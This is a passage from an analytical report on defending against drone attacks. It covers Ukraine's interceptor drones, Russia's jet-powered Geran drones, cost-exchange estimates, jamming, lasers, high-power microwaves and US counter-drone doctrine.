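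Figures for Shaheds alone are more believable. Yuriy Cherevashenko, a senior air force commander, told Reuters in April that interceptors brought down 40 per cent of Russia's long-range attack drones, up from about 25 per cent in winter. At March's launch rate, that would be 2,600 a month. *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026), in Ukrainska Pravda, reports that Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, counted just over 2,100 for April. His total also covers helicopters, so a third is a safer estimate than 40 per cent. The share was much higher near Kyiv, where interceptors accounted for 70 per cent of Shaheds shot down in February, according to Just Security, but the capital has better defences than most of the country.

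Interceptors stopped a third of the attack, which is still a large contribution from a weapon that Ukraine barely used a year earlier. Jamming and guns stopped much of the rest. Fedorov had set a target of stopping 95 per cent of all long-range drones. Air force data showed a rate of just over 85 per cent in February, and Fedorov put the April figure at 90 per cent.

### Russia turns to jets

Russia's early responses to the interceptors were small changes to its existing Shahed drones, and none worked for long. It added rear-facing cameras so that operators could spot an interceptor coming from behind, air-to-air missiles to threaten Ukrainian helicopters, and then jammers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026).

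Jet engines worked much better. The Geran-3, which reached the Russian army in early 2025, was essentially a Geran-2 with a small Chinese turbojet and flew at 300 to 350 km/h. Ukrainian interceptors shot some down on 30 November 2025, reportedly for the first time (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s interceptor drone downs Russia’s jet-propelled Shahed UAV in historic first*, 2025). The Geran-4 has an engine with twice the thrust and cruises at up to 500 km/h. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, says the jet-powered drones can reach 650 km/h as they close in on a target.

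An interceptor flying at 300 km/h closes on an oncoming jet-powered Geran-4 at 800 km/h. A pilot who first sees the Geran-4 at 500 metres has a little over two seconds to hit it. A pilot chasing a 200 km/h Shahed from behind would have 18 seconds from the same distance.

Jets can also cut the time gun teams have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). The jets' higher speed alone would cut it to about 20 seconds, so six seconds is probably the worst case, in which a jet passes high overhead and crosses only the edge of the gun's range.

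Russia launched 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025 but 1,400 by early June 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones* (2026). Texty's *A war of drones* (2026), by Ukrainian data journalists, gives about 350 for June and 1,500 for July. The Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media gives about 2,800 for August in *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*.

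Some official figures don't fit this series. Cherevashenko said in April that 15 to 20 per cent of Shaheds were already jets, which would mean at least 600 in a month. In November the prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, warned of up to 6,500 jets that month, a twelvefold rise from about 530 in August (Myronyshena 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). But the August figure reported elsewhere is 2,800, more than five times as high. Russia launched 1,126 jets in the last full week of November, a pace of about 4,800 a month, so the true rise since August was probably less than twofold.

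The interception rate fell at once. Ukraine had been shooting down 95 to 98 per cent of propeller Shaheds in the winter, according to an earlier article in Meduza (2026). On 27 August it shot down 88 per cent of all drones, and four days later 79 per cent. In September it stopped about 1,500 of 2,730 jets, or 55 per cent, while still stopping more than 90 per cent of propeller Shaheds. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) reports these figures from an address by President Volodymyr Zelensky. His only reason to understate the figure for jets would have been to win more help from allies, which he was seeking.

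Vladimir Putin claimed that month, while dismissing talk of a truce in the air, that Ukraine had no "antidote" to the jets.

### Faster interceptors

In August Ukraine's defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, said that four types of interceptor could potentially shoot down jets and that the task was to build thousands of them. An unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that Ukraine had only a few hundred, Meduza reports. By the start of October, Zelensky said that five types were in testing and that he expected one of them to reach about 400 units by the end of the month, according to *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones* (Taradiuk, 2026).

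Four hundred interceptors is very few. If half hit, they would destroy 200 jets, as many as Russia launches in about 30 hours at its late November pace.

The main bottleneck is the engine. Ukraine imports most of the engines for its interceptors and makes turbojets only in small quantities. Rakhmanin says in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) that Russia has at least two turbojet plants and also buys cheap Chinese engines that Ukraine cannot get. Guidance is also expensive because the interceptor has so little time to correct its course. Rakhmanin says cheap versions cost $15,000 to $20,000 and ones good enough for the job cost $45,000 to $100,000. He compares the resulting interceptor to a small cruise missile.

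Manufacturers, who have products to sell, are more hopeful. F-Drones bills its jet-powered interceptor as low-cost in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Company F-Drones Develops Low-Cost F-Jet 80 Interceptor to Counter Shaheds* (2026), but was still developing it in late October. The government is also funding alternatives. It began testing cheap interceptor missiles in May, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine developing new low-cost way to down Russian Shahed-type drones* (2026). In October it opened grant contests for Ukrainian air-to-air missiles and radars, with turbojets to follow, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *We need asymmetric effect*.

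Meanwhile, Ukraine stopped a growing share of the jet drones. h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) gives the military's count for 22–28 November, when Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126, or 77 per cent. Drapatyi put the share at 80 per cent for early December.

It is unclear how much of that recovery came from the new interceptors. At the end of September, fighter aircraft and conventional air defence were still stopping most of the jet drones that were intercepted, a method The New Voice of Ukraine calls disproportionately expensive. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) quotes a charity run by the activist Serhii Sternenko, which puts the cost of stopping one jet drone at $2,000 to $4 million. The upper figure is about the price of a Patriot missile. The charity supports interceptor drones, so it has an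 interest in showing a large gap, and the lower figure looks too low for anything that can reliably catch a Geran-4. If Ukraine raised its interception rate by firing more missiles, its defence improved but its cost-exchange ratio worsened.

### The cost spiral

The jet-powered Geran-3 arrived in early 2025, according to Meduza, and Reuters reports that an interceptor first destroyed a Shahed at around the same time. Ukraine's interceptors therefore can't explain why Russia designed the jet, although Meduza argues that Russia developed it because interceptors had made the old drones ineffective.

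They do help to explain why it built thousands of them in 2026. The shift to mass production came just after the interceptors' share of kills rose over the spring. In July the Ukrainian drone expert known as Flash made the same link in The Public, saying that Ukraine was shooting down 92 to 96 per cent of conventional Shaheds and that the fall in launches might mean factories were changing over. The cheap defence therefore reduced the size of the attack for a few months, but by November the monthly total was back above 6,000.

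One way to tell whether the jet was worth its price is to divide that price by the share of jets that get through, as CSIS did for the Shahed. Nobody outside Russia knows what a jet costs. Meduza says estimates put it at several times the old price, so suppose $120,000, about three and a half times the $35,000 that CSIS gives for the Geran-2.

| Period in 2026 | Share of propeller drones stopped | Cost of each that gets through | Share of jets stopped | Cost of each that gets through |
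|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 90% | $350,000 | 55% | $267,000 |
| Late November | 91%, with decoys | $389,000 | 77% | $522,000 |
| Early December | 95% | $700,000 | 80% | $600,000 |

The jet was the better buy in September but not clearly better by late November, and the early December gap is too small to mean much because the price is a guess. Russia also benefits because each jet costs more to stop, which these calculations don't include.

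If half of the interceptors hit, killing a propeller drone costs about $5,000. Killing a jet drone costs $30,000 to $40,000 with the cheap interceptors that Rakhmanin priced, and $90,000 to $200,000 with the good ones. A jet drone costs the attacker about three and a half times as much as a propeller drone, but killing it costs the defender six to 40 times as much. The cost-exchange ratio therefore rises from 0.14 to between 0.25 and 1.7.

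Ukraine cannot afford the upper end of that range. Its military spending is less than half of Russia's, according to Just Security, so if both sides put the same fraction of their budgets into this contest, Ukraine must spend less than about half of a target's cost to destroy it. Against a $120,000 jet, that means at most $60,000 per kill, or $30,000 per interceptor if half of them hit. Only the cheaper, less capable versions meet that price. Money from allies or a higher hit rate would raise the limit.

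Zelensky said in September that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained internal Russian documents showing that Russia planned to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle while their operators look for a target). He was calling for more sanctions at the time, and no outsider has seen the documents. If all the money went on $120,000 jet drones, it would buy 100,000 of them, or about 270 a day, compared with 161 a day in late November. Stopping 80 per cent of the 100,000 at $60,000 each would cost Ukraine $4.8 billion.

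So far, Ukraine's cheap interceptors have pushed Russia towards a more expensive weapon, which has in turn made defence more expensive. The cheap interceptors remain useful because Russia still launches propeller drones in large numbers and would go back to relying on them if Ukraine stopped defending against them.

### Ukrainian drones over Russia

Ukraine's own long-range campaign is a rough test of this account. Russia's defence ministry says it shot down 15,800 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, after 19,000 in October. *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, adds up the ministry's daily reports to more than 122,000 for the year. The daily average of claimed shootdowns rose from 118 at the start of the year to more than 500 in November, and the ministry claimed 1,441 on one night.

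These numbers don't give an interception rate, because neither side says how many drones Ukraine launched. They may also be inflated. At $55,000 each, the reported price of Ukraine's FP-1, the drones in the November count would have cost about $870 million, a lot for a government whose president says a budget shortfall is holding back its interceptors. Either many of the drones were decoys or much cheaper models, or the ministry is exaggerating. Owl Insight thinks the ministry's data are almost certainly manipulated, since Russians keep posting pictures of burning targets.

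Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) reports that Ukrainian strikes that month hit 17 refineries, airfields and ships and affected about 60 per cent of Russia's oil refining capacity. Militarnyi is a Ukrainian outlet, and a strike can affect a refinery without shutting it down, so the lost output was probably well below 60 per cent. Even so, the damage shows that many drones get through.

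As long as enough cheap drones get through, an attacker has little reason to pay for faster ones and can send more instead. Ukraine has done roughly this against Russia. Its campaign fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because Ukraine has also had less money and fewer engines for building jet drones, and Russia has a much larger territory to defend, with refineries spread across thousands of kilometres.

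### What the interception rate leaves out

An interception rate is a share of the drones launched, so it can stay level while the damage grows. In March 2026 Ukraine stopped a little under 85 per cent of the drones, and a little over 1,000 got through, about 33 a day. In the week of 22 to 28 November it stopped 83 per cent. In *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, Vivdych (2026) counts 255 jets and about 70 other drones that got through that week, or about 46 a day. The interception rate for jets rose from 55 per cent in September to 77 per cent in late November, but the number getting through fell by only about a quarter, from 47 a day to 36, because Russia was launching about 50 per cent more of them.

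Decoys make the rate even harder to interpret. If 40 of 100 drones are decoys, roughly the share in Anokhin's count, and a defence stops 85 of the 100, the rate is 85% whether the 15 that get through are all decoys or all armed. In the first case no armed drone reaches its target, and in the second a quarter of the 60 armed drones do. Some of the drones counted as stopped also went astray because of jamming, which the air force has to infer from tracks that wandered off or vanished.

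Drones can be useful to Russia even when Ukraine stops them. British Defence Intelligence notes that they complicate Ukraine's air defence and so help Russia's best missiles survive. A few ballistic missiles arrive during the night while crews are busy with the drones.

CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion*, a study of damage reports from 2023 to early 2026, found that damage from the drones that get through rose sharply and became concentrated in front-line and southern regions, big cities, and places with power plants, industry and ports. Damage in Kyiv has increased since the jets arrived. *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (Rannou, 2026) reports that trackers detected more than 630 drones over the city between 1 August and 20 October 2026, twice as many as in the same period of 2025. An overnight bombardment on 20 August killed 15 people, and drones killed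 two more during the day.

Ukraine stopped 86 per cent of the drones launched at it in 2025. On 14 January 2026, after months of drone and missile strikes on power stations and the grid, Zelensky declared a nationwide energy emergency.

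## Jamming, lasers and microwaves

An interceptor drone flies only once, so Ukraine needs at least one for every Shahed it stops this way, and more when crews miss. Jammers, lasers and microwave weapons run on electricity, so each shot costs almost nothing. The main expense is the equipment, which has to be near whatever the attacker chooses to hit. Ukraine has used jammers on a large scale for years. Lasers have a few dozen known kills in war, and the best public evidence for microwave weapons is a manufacturer's demonstration.

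### Jamming and false signals

A Shahed drone works out its position from satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they reach it. A transmitter on the ground can jam the signals by drowning them in noise, or spoof them by sending imitations that make the drone calculate the wrong position. A drone that loses the signals falls back on its motion sensor, whose error grows by about 2 kilometres for every 100 kilometres flown, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*. If it loses them 50 kilometres from its target, it misses by about a kilometre. If it loses them 5 kilometres away, it misses by about 100 metres, which may still be close enough to damage a large power station. Jammers therefore work best in a wide belt, so that drones lose the signals far from their targets.

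Spoofing can send a drone much further off course. A developer with the call sign Alchemist, who commands the Ukrainian electronic warfare unit Night Watch, said his team had made some weapons "think they are in Peru".

The Ukrainian air force lists Russian drones that vanish or wander off as "lost". On 2 October 2024 it lost track of 23 of 105 drones (22 per cent). On the night of 1 December it lost track of 50 of 110 (45 per cent), according to an Institute for the Study of War analysis in Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. Some of the drones strayed into Russia or Belarus.

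Those figures are for single nights, and they include decoys. Janes reports that on the night of 16 June 2025 Russia launched 440 drones and decoys, of which the air force shot down 262 and listed 166, or 38 per cent, as lost. Only 280 of the 440 were Shaheds, and the other 160 nearly match the number lost. If most of the lost drones were decoys, which would have done little damage anyway, jamming prevented much less damage that night than the 38 per cent suggests.

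Russia responded with a better antenna, made up of several small ones, called elements, that together can detect and reject false signals. Until recently, a defender needed more transmitters in range than the antenna had elements, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*. Russia's move from four elements to 16 therefore raised the minimum from five transmitters to 17.

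Anokhin names the new antenna as one reason hits rose from about 3 per cent of launches in early 2025 to 17 per cent that December. The other reasons were short flights to targets near the border, cameras and modems that let operators steer round defences, and the number of drones. The data don't show how much each factor contributed. In July 2025, though, a representative of Night Watch told Trench Art that Ukraine was losing its war on the Shaheds.

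Alchemist told Forces News that his team had tried more than a hundred conventional systems against the antenna and that none had worked. A new version of the team's own jammer, the Lima, then worked. The Lima's claimed success rate against Russian glide bombs is up to 98 per cent, and Alchemist told The Kyiv Independent that Limas had also become very good at diverting Shaheds.

A Lima station costs up to 3 million hryvnia, or €58,000, according to Politico's *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles*. Alchemist, who has an obvious interest in the spending, estimates that $1 billion would cover all of Ukraine against Shaheds and cruise missiles, and that another $800 million would extend the coverage to ballistic missiles.

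Most surprisingly, he says that jamming diverted 58 of 59 Kinzhals, ballistic missiles that Russian aircraft launch and that Ukraine otherwise needs Patriots to stop. The head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces confirmed the figure to The Kyiv Independent. Diverting one Kinzhal takes 32 Limas, which together cost about €1.9 million, roughly half the price of one Patriot interceptor, and can be reused. But both men work in electronic warfare, and a diverted missile still lands somewhere with its warhead. Alchemist is more cautious about the Iskander, a ground-launched ballistic missile, saying only that its accuracy has worsened from 10 metres to between 100 metres and more than a kilometre. Russian ballistic missiles still injured seven people in Kyiv on the night of 25 November 2026.

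### Drones that need no outside signal

Jamming affects a drone only if the drone depends on an outside signal. Fibre-optic FPV drones have no radio link to jam, and drones with machine vision can finish an attack after losing theirs. A drone that recognises the ground beneath it can also navigate without satellites. But the fibre spool adds weight and limits the range, and a camera is much less useful in fog or over open water.

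Ukraine guides some attack drones by fibre to protect them from jamming, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers are fitting fibre to cheaper drones and using some fibre-guided FPVs as radio relays, which extends the range of other drones to as much as 60 kilometres.

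Russia has also fitted some Shaheds with cameras and radio control, and now sends them after moving targets behind the front. Their operators can react to what they see, but the radio link gives Ukrainian jammers another signal to attack.

### Lasers

A laser weapon holds a beam of light on one spot of a drone until the structure fails or the parts inside overheat. Israel's Iron Beam, a project led by the company Rafael, has a 100-kilowatt beam and needs several seconds per target, according to Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?*. About 30 per cent of the electricity becomes light, so five seconds of firing uses 1.7 megajoules, or about half a kilowatt-hour, which costs around ten cents. The Times of Israel's *Surge in drone attacks sharpens focus on laser defense* reports that a senior official in Britain's DragonFire laser programme put the cost of a shot at about £10, which presumably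 covers more than electricity.

The other 70 per cent becomes heat. A 100-kilowatt laser has to get rid of about 230 kilowatts of heat while it fires, and a more powerful one needs a larger cooling system, which is partly why engineers can't simply increase the power. The beam also has to stay on the same spot of a moving drone, because if it drifts, it warms a large area without damaging it.

A laser can attack only one drone at a time. Suppose it needs five seconds to destroy a drone and three to aim at the next, and that drones fly straight towards it. *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) gives Iron Beam's intended range as up to about 10 kilometres. A Shahed at 180 km/h covers that in 200 seconds, long enough for the laser to destroy 25. A jet-powered Geran-4 at 500 km/h covers it in 72 seconds, long enough for nine. With a range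 of 1 kilometre, the numbers fall to two Shaheds or one jet. Iron Beam's real figure is probably well below 25, because the beam weakens with distance and a former head of Israel's air defences, Ran Kochav, told Globes that it works only at very short ranges.

Fog, dust and cloud also weaken the laser beam. Fog hampers Ukraine's interceptor pilots too, so an attacker who waits for a foggy night can strike when both defences are weaker.

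Israel has the longest record of using lasers against drones in war. In late 2024 its forces used lasers to shoot down drones launched by the Lebanese group Hezbollah. The military put the number at 35, out of nearly 1,000 drones it shot down on all fronts, according to The Jerusalem Post. The defence ministry's research chief, Daniel Gold, said there were more than 40, and told Janes that the lasers did not include Iron Beam, which was still in development.

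Iron Beam itself has done much less. The ministry declared it operational in September 2025 and delivered the first system that December. When Hezbollah joined the war in March 2026, dozens of drones crossed Israel's northern border, and soldiers shot some down from helicopters or with assault rifles. The air force said on 1 May that it needed 14 batteries to make a significant difference.

Zomer reports that in August a senior defence official said the military had one Iron Beam, that it was still not operational and that the ministry had ordered no more. People at Rafael said it needed further adjustments, although the company's chairman had predicted earlier in the year that it would be ready in a few days. Israel had already tested the laser together with its Iron Dome missiles, as Greenberg (2026) reported on 1 July in *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam*. In November, The Jerusalem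 Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* reported that Israel was making good progress on building more Iron Beams and expected to use them more widely by the end of the year.

Ukraine announced its own laser kill on 25 November 2026. A laser called Blysk shot down a jet-powered Geran near unnamed infrastructure, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a drone specialist known as Flash who advises Zelensky's office. Cazalet (2026), in *Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran*, judges from the footage that the target was almost certainly a Geran-4. The footage makes this better evidence than earlier laser claims by Türkiye, Russia and the United States, which came without video.

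Ukraine reported shooting down one drone with the laser, in a week when Russia was launching about 160 jets a day. Cook (2026) reports in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* that the manufacturer, Carmine Sky, claims a range of up to 1 kilometre. A Geran-4 flying straight at the Blysk laser would cross that distance in about seven seconds, so a Blysk can probably stop one jet heading for its own site but not a group of them. Beskrestnov himself called the technology "very complex and financially expensive".

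The American navy's 60-kilowatt HELIOS laser, on the destroyer USS *Preble*, has also destroyed drones in exercises and on deployment. Only one ship has it, and Defense Magazine's *The Laser Revolution in Counter-UAS* notes mixed reports about whether it can sustain full power. The Pentagon awarded contracts in 2026 for 150-kilowatt prototypes. The American military has acknowledged using lasers against drones in the Middle East, but without a count of kills it is hard to say how much they helped.

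A laser can also hit the wrong target. In February 2026, American forces near El Paso, Texas, mistakenly used one to shoot down a US government drone, and the aviation authority closed the airspace. Britain's DragonFire laser is still in trials.

### High-power microwaves

A microwave weapon sends out a short, intense burst of radio waves. The waves create currents in a drone's wiring that disrupt or burn out its electronics. The beam spreads out, so one pulse can hit every drone inside it. Fibre-optic control and machine vision do not protect a drone, because it still needs working electronics to fly.

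The spreading beam also limits the range. The power reaching each square metre falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the range takes four times the power from the same antenna. A metal enclosure around the electronics can reflect much of the pulse, but it adds weight and cost, and any wire or gap lets some energy in. A Shahed's airframe is mainly fibreglass and gives little protection, but Russia could put a metal box round the flight computer. The beam can also damage friendly drones, radios and vehicles, a serious drawback near a front line crowded with both sides' drones.

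The best-known test took place on 26 August 2025 at Camp Atterbury, a National Guard base in Indiana. Epirus, the Californian company that makes the Leonidas weapon, organised it, according to Army Recognition's *US Army Demonstrates Epirus Leonidas Electromagnetic Weapon to Neutralize 49 Drones Simultaneously*, although the headline credits the US Army. Epirus invited officials from the American government and nine allied countries. Axios, the only news organisation there, reported on the test in *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025).

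By the company's account, in Epirus (2025), Leonidas disabled all 61 drones in five scenarios:

- two groups of three drones, approaching from opposite directions
- two drones close together, of which a spectator chose the one to hit first
- a single drone, which the weapon dropped into a chosen safe zone
- three drones at different distances
- 49 quadcopters of two types, which it disabled with a single pulse

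The last result is impressive, and Axios's reporter saw all 49 drones fall. But 61 out of 61 is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because drones hit by the same pulse are not separate trials, and the 61 seem to have taken only about seven shots. A weapon that worked on two shots in three would still succeed on all seven about 6 per cent of the time.

The test conditions also favored the weapon. Epirus chose the scenarios and describes the event as "optimized for in-person viewing", within the limits of the site. It doesn't give the distance to the drones, which is the most important number for a weapon whose effect fades so quickly with distance. The test also didn't include anything like a Shahed. However, the weapon was a 2022 design, and Epirus expects its newer version to more than double the range and lethality.

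CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025) calls microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms. It also warns that the Pentagon's tests create false confidence, because their copies of enemy drones are unrealistic and their trials of electromagnetic weapons are low-fidelity. Both judgements can be right, since hitting many targets at once is an advantage in principle, and poor tests can't confirm or refute it.

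Testing has become more consistent since then. In 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force published common standards for measuring every system, and in September it applied them at Falcon Peak, a month-long exercise where companies showed their equipment. But the task force shares the results only with the armed services and other federal agencies, according to *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026). Outsiders still have no independent figures for Leonidas's range or how often it works.

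### Cost per shot and cost per site

When a shot is almost free, the cost of a kill is roughly the price of the system divided by the number of drones it destroys over its life. Globes reports that an Iron Beam costs tens of millions of shekels, which would be about $15 million if the figure is 50 million. The US Navy paid far more, about $75 million each, for two directed-energy prototypes it ordered in 2018. The table compares these prices with about $2 million for a group of 32 Lima jammers, and excludes the cost of crews and repairs.

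| Drones stopped over the system's life | 32 Lima jammers | Laser at $15 million | Navy prototype at $75 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200,000 | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 100 | $20,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $1,500 | $7,500 |

Interceptors can down propeller drones for about $5,000 per kill, so a $15 million laser would need 3,000 kills to match them on cost. Several Israeli laser systems made 35 to 40 kills between them in the autumn of 2024. Against jets, the better fast interceptors cost $90,000 to $200,000 per kill, so the laser would match them after 75 to 167 kills. However, it would have much less time to make each kill.

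The number of sites can change these figures more than the number of drones does. Suppose Ukraine put one laser at each of 100 power stations and substations, for $1.5 billion. Russia has recently launched about 6,000 drones a month, or 72,000 a year. If the lasers destroyed a tenth of them, they would make 36,000 kills in five years, at about $42,000 each. That is slightly more than the $35,000 price of a Shahed, but well below the $120,000 assumed for a jet. With 500 sites and the same number of kills, each kill would cost about $208,000, because most of the lasers would be idle most of the time.

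Russia could also send many drones to one site. On the generous assumptions above, a laser with a 10-kilometre range stops 25 Shaheds, so a site that might face 60 of them needs three lasers, and one that might face 60 jets needs seven, which would cost $105 million. The defender has to buy enough lasers for the largest likely attack at every site, even if Russia only attacks one. More powerful lasers would need less time per target but would cost more.

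Microwave weapons could avoid part of this problem. If one pulse really can stop 49 drones, a site needs about as many weapons against 50 drones as against ten. But each site still needs its own weapons, and Epirus did not publish a price with its results.

A laser can also protect a power station without shooting down any drones, if Russia avoids the station because of it, much as Patriots keep bombers away. A $15 million laser is worth buying to protect a $100 million generator if it lowers the chance of losing the generator over its lifetime by 15 percentage points. However, Russia may then send the drones to another station, which would need a laser too.

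Lasers can't realistically cover a whole country. A laser with a 10-kilometre range covers about 314 square kilometres, so covering Ukraine's 600,000 would take at least 1,900 of them and cost about $29 billion. They would also be of little use in fog. Alchemist estimates $1 billion for jammers. Even if the true figure is several times higher, jamming is the only one of the three methods that a country at war could afford to use over most of its territory. But Russia has overcome jamming once, with an antenna that left more than a hundred of Ukraine's systems useless until engineers found a way round it.

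## Counter-swarm doctrine

Armies use doctrine, the official guidance that tells units how to fight, to settle who uses a jammer or a gun, against which drones and on whose order. Without those decisions, the weapons do little good. The United States has published a great deal of doctrine on drones and keeps rewriting it. The main text of recent years, the U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), replaced a manual from 2017. Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* reports a new edition in May 2025, and the army is already revising it again, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'*.

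### Every unit defends itself

The army's 2023 manual makes drone defence the duty of every soldier and unit, not just air-defence specialists. Small drones are hard for air-defence radars to track, and one person can launch them from a field, so the soldiers underneath are often the first to notice them. Those soldiers may also be the only people who can act, because most American brigades, formations of several thousand soldiers, have air-defence staff but no air-defence weapons.

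The army gave up much of its short-range air defence in the early 2000s and is rebuilding it slowly. In 2024 it announced nine counter-drone batteries with 15 to 20 launchers apiece, each launcher holding four Coyotes, which are small jet-powered interceptors. If one battery covered a division's front of nearly 20 miles, it would have at most about four loaded missiles per mile. CNAS calls this "incredibly thin".

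Ordinary companies therefore do most of the work. The army tells them to post air guards 500 metres to 1.5 kilometres away. The guards scan the sky up to 20 degrees above the horizon, roughly the span of an open hand at arm's length. Soldiers who receive a warning freeze, because movement attracts attention, and then take cover. If the commander decides to shoot, everyone fires at one point ahead of the drone until it has flown past. For the smallest drones, that point is about 45 metres ahead, or half a football field. A drone at 60 km/h covers this distance in under three seconds, so a squad has little time to put enough bullets in its path, and the method fails if the drone turns.

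The best American evidence for the principle comes from a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division that guarded eight bases in the Middle East. Between October 2023 and February 2024 it shot down 93 of about 115 drones, and most of the soldiers who did so were not air defenders. Three of them shot down 28. This shows that ordinary soldiers can learn to shoot down drones, but the brigade did not face a massed attack. The drones usually came in ones and twos, and the largest attack was five Shahed-136s arriving 15 minutes apart.

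A European paper, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) and apparently from RUSI, is more specific about equipment. It proposes giving every platoon a drone detector and a jammer, and every company passive sensors that can identify a drone without transmitting. Remote-controlled guns already on vehicles would be upgraded to shoot at drones. This is a proposal from researchers, not any army's official doctrine, but it addresses a weakness in the American approach. CNAS finds that American infantry have a duty to defend themselves against drones but lack handheld weapons for doing so.

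Ukraine applies the principle only near the front, where most soldiers carry a cheap analyser that picks up drones' radio signals. It relies on specialists such as interceptor crews against Shaheds, because most units cannot reach a drone that passes over them at night on its way across the country.

### The task force and its guides

The Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401) in August 2025 to stop its services from buying and testing counter-drone equipment separately. The Army leads the task force, with participation from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. At its summit a year later, its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said "we've got a ton of work to do" (Vincent 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*).

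Its most practical product is the 2026 *Counter-Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Quick Reference Guide*, published in September. *Military publishes handbook* (Nieberg, 2026) describes the guide as a catalogue of American counter-drone equipment with advice for troops on the ground. The guide divides the job into four steps: detect the drone, track and identify it, defeat it, and report it. Much of the advice was already in the 2023 manual, including the football-field rule and the warning that litter can reveal a position. The main change is that people outside the army can now find the advice in one place, since earlier editions were classified. The task force states in the guide that it is no substitute for doctrine.

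Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* explains the "Five Ds" in the 90-page handbook the task force released in July 2026: detect, deny, disrupt, defeat and discipline. To deny is to hide or move what the drone is looking for, and to disrupt is to make its flight difficult, mostly by jamming. Defeat, which includes shooting the drone down, is the measure the task force wants defenders to use least. Discipline means having clear authority and rehearsed procedures for when identification is incomplete.

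This order suits defense against a small camera drone over an American base. In December 2023 unidentified drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on and off for 17 days, and the air force moved its F-22 fighters elsewhere before officials could establish whose drones they were. Shooting one down might have hurt somebody on the ground, while moving the jets kept them out of view. The order suits a Shahed raid less well because, although denial still helps if done beforehand, a crew with two minutes' warning has to shoot or take cover.

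### Which weapon takes which target

American and Ukrainian forces use their layers of air defense in opposite orders. An American warship fires its longest-range missiles first, then shorter-range ones, then its guns, to get as many chances as possible to stop an attack. Ukraine sends mobile gun teams against Shaheds first and saves Patriots and other costly missiles for drones about to hit something critical.

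The order in which a defence uses guns and missiles makes a large difference to cost. Suppose 60 drones attack, guns stop 70 per cent of the drones that reach them, and missiles, fired once at each target, stop 90 per cent. If the missiles fire first, the defence uses 60 missiles and about two drones get through. If the guns fire first, about two drones still get through, but the defence uses only 18 missiles. At $1 million a missile, that saves $42 million.

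CNAS suggests that the navy consider the Ukrainian order but says the idea needs more analysis. Ukraine can place gun teams hundreds of kilometres in front of a power station, which leaves room behind them for a second layer. This is harder at sea because a ship carries its guns on its own deck, and a drone that survives them is too close for most missiles. The commander of the destroyer USS *Carney* said that many engagements in the Red Sea lasted 9 to 20 seconds.

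A ship can use cheap weapons as its first layer of defense only if something carries them away from the ship, such as a fighter armed with guided rockets. In 2025 the US Navy also planned to put Coyotes and a larger interceptor, the Roadrunner, on destroyers. Both are cheap by naval standards, but CNAS prices a Coyote at $126,500 and a Roadrunner at about $500,000, which are 3.6 and 14 times the cost of a $35,000 Shahed. A sailor on USS *Mason* found a cheaper method by trying the ship's 5-inch gun against Houthi drones. A destroyer carries 600 shells for that gun.

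The table combines CNAS's recommendations with Ukrainian practice.

| Target | What should engage it | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Patriot, THAAD, SM-3 or SM-6 | Nothing, since few other weapons can stop it |
| Shahed-type drone | Jamming, guns, rockets, interceptor drones | Patriots and costly air-to-air missiles, unless the target is critical |
| Small drone with a radio link | Jamming, then guns | All missiles |
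| Small drone on optical fibre or with its own guidance | Guns, nets, cover | Jammers, which have no link to break |
| Many small drones at once | Microwaves as the last layer, guns | Lasers, which take one target at a time |

Commanders also have to decide where to put the weapons. Under the army's manual, they choose between spreading fire equally in all directions and concentrating it towards the most likely approach or the most important asset, since the same guns can't do both. Each brigade therefore keeps a ranked list of what it most needs to protect and revises it as the fighting moves.

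### Holding fire and knowing what to shoot

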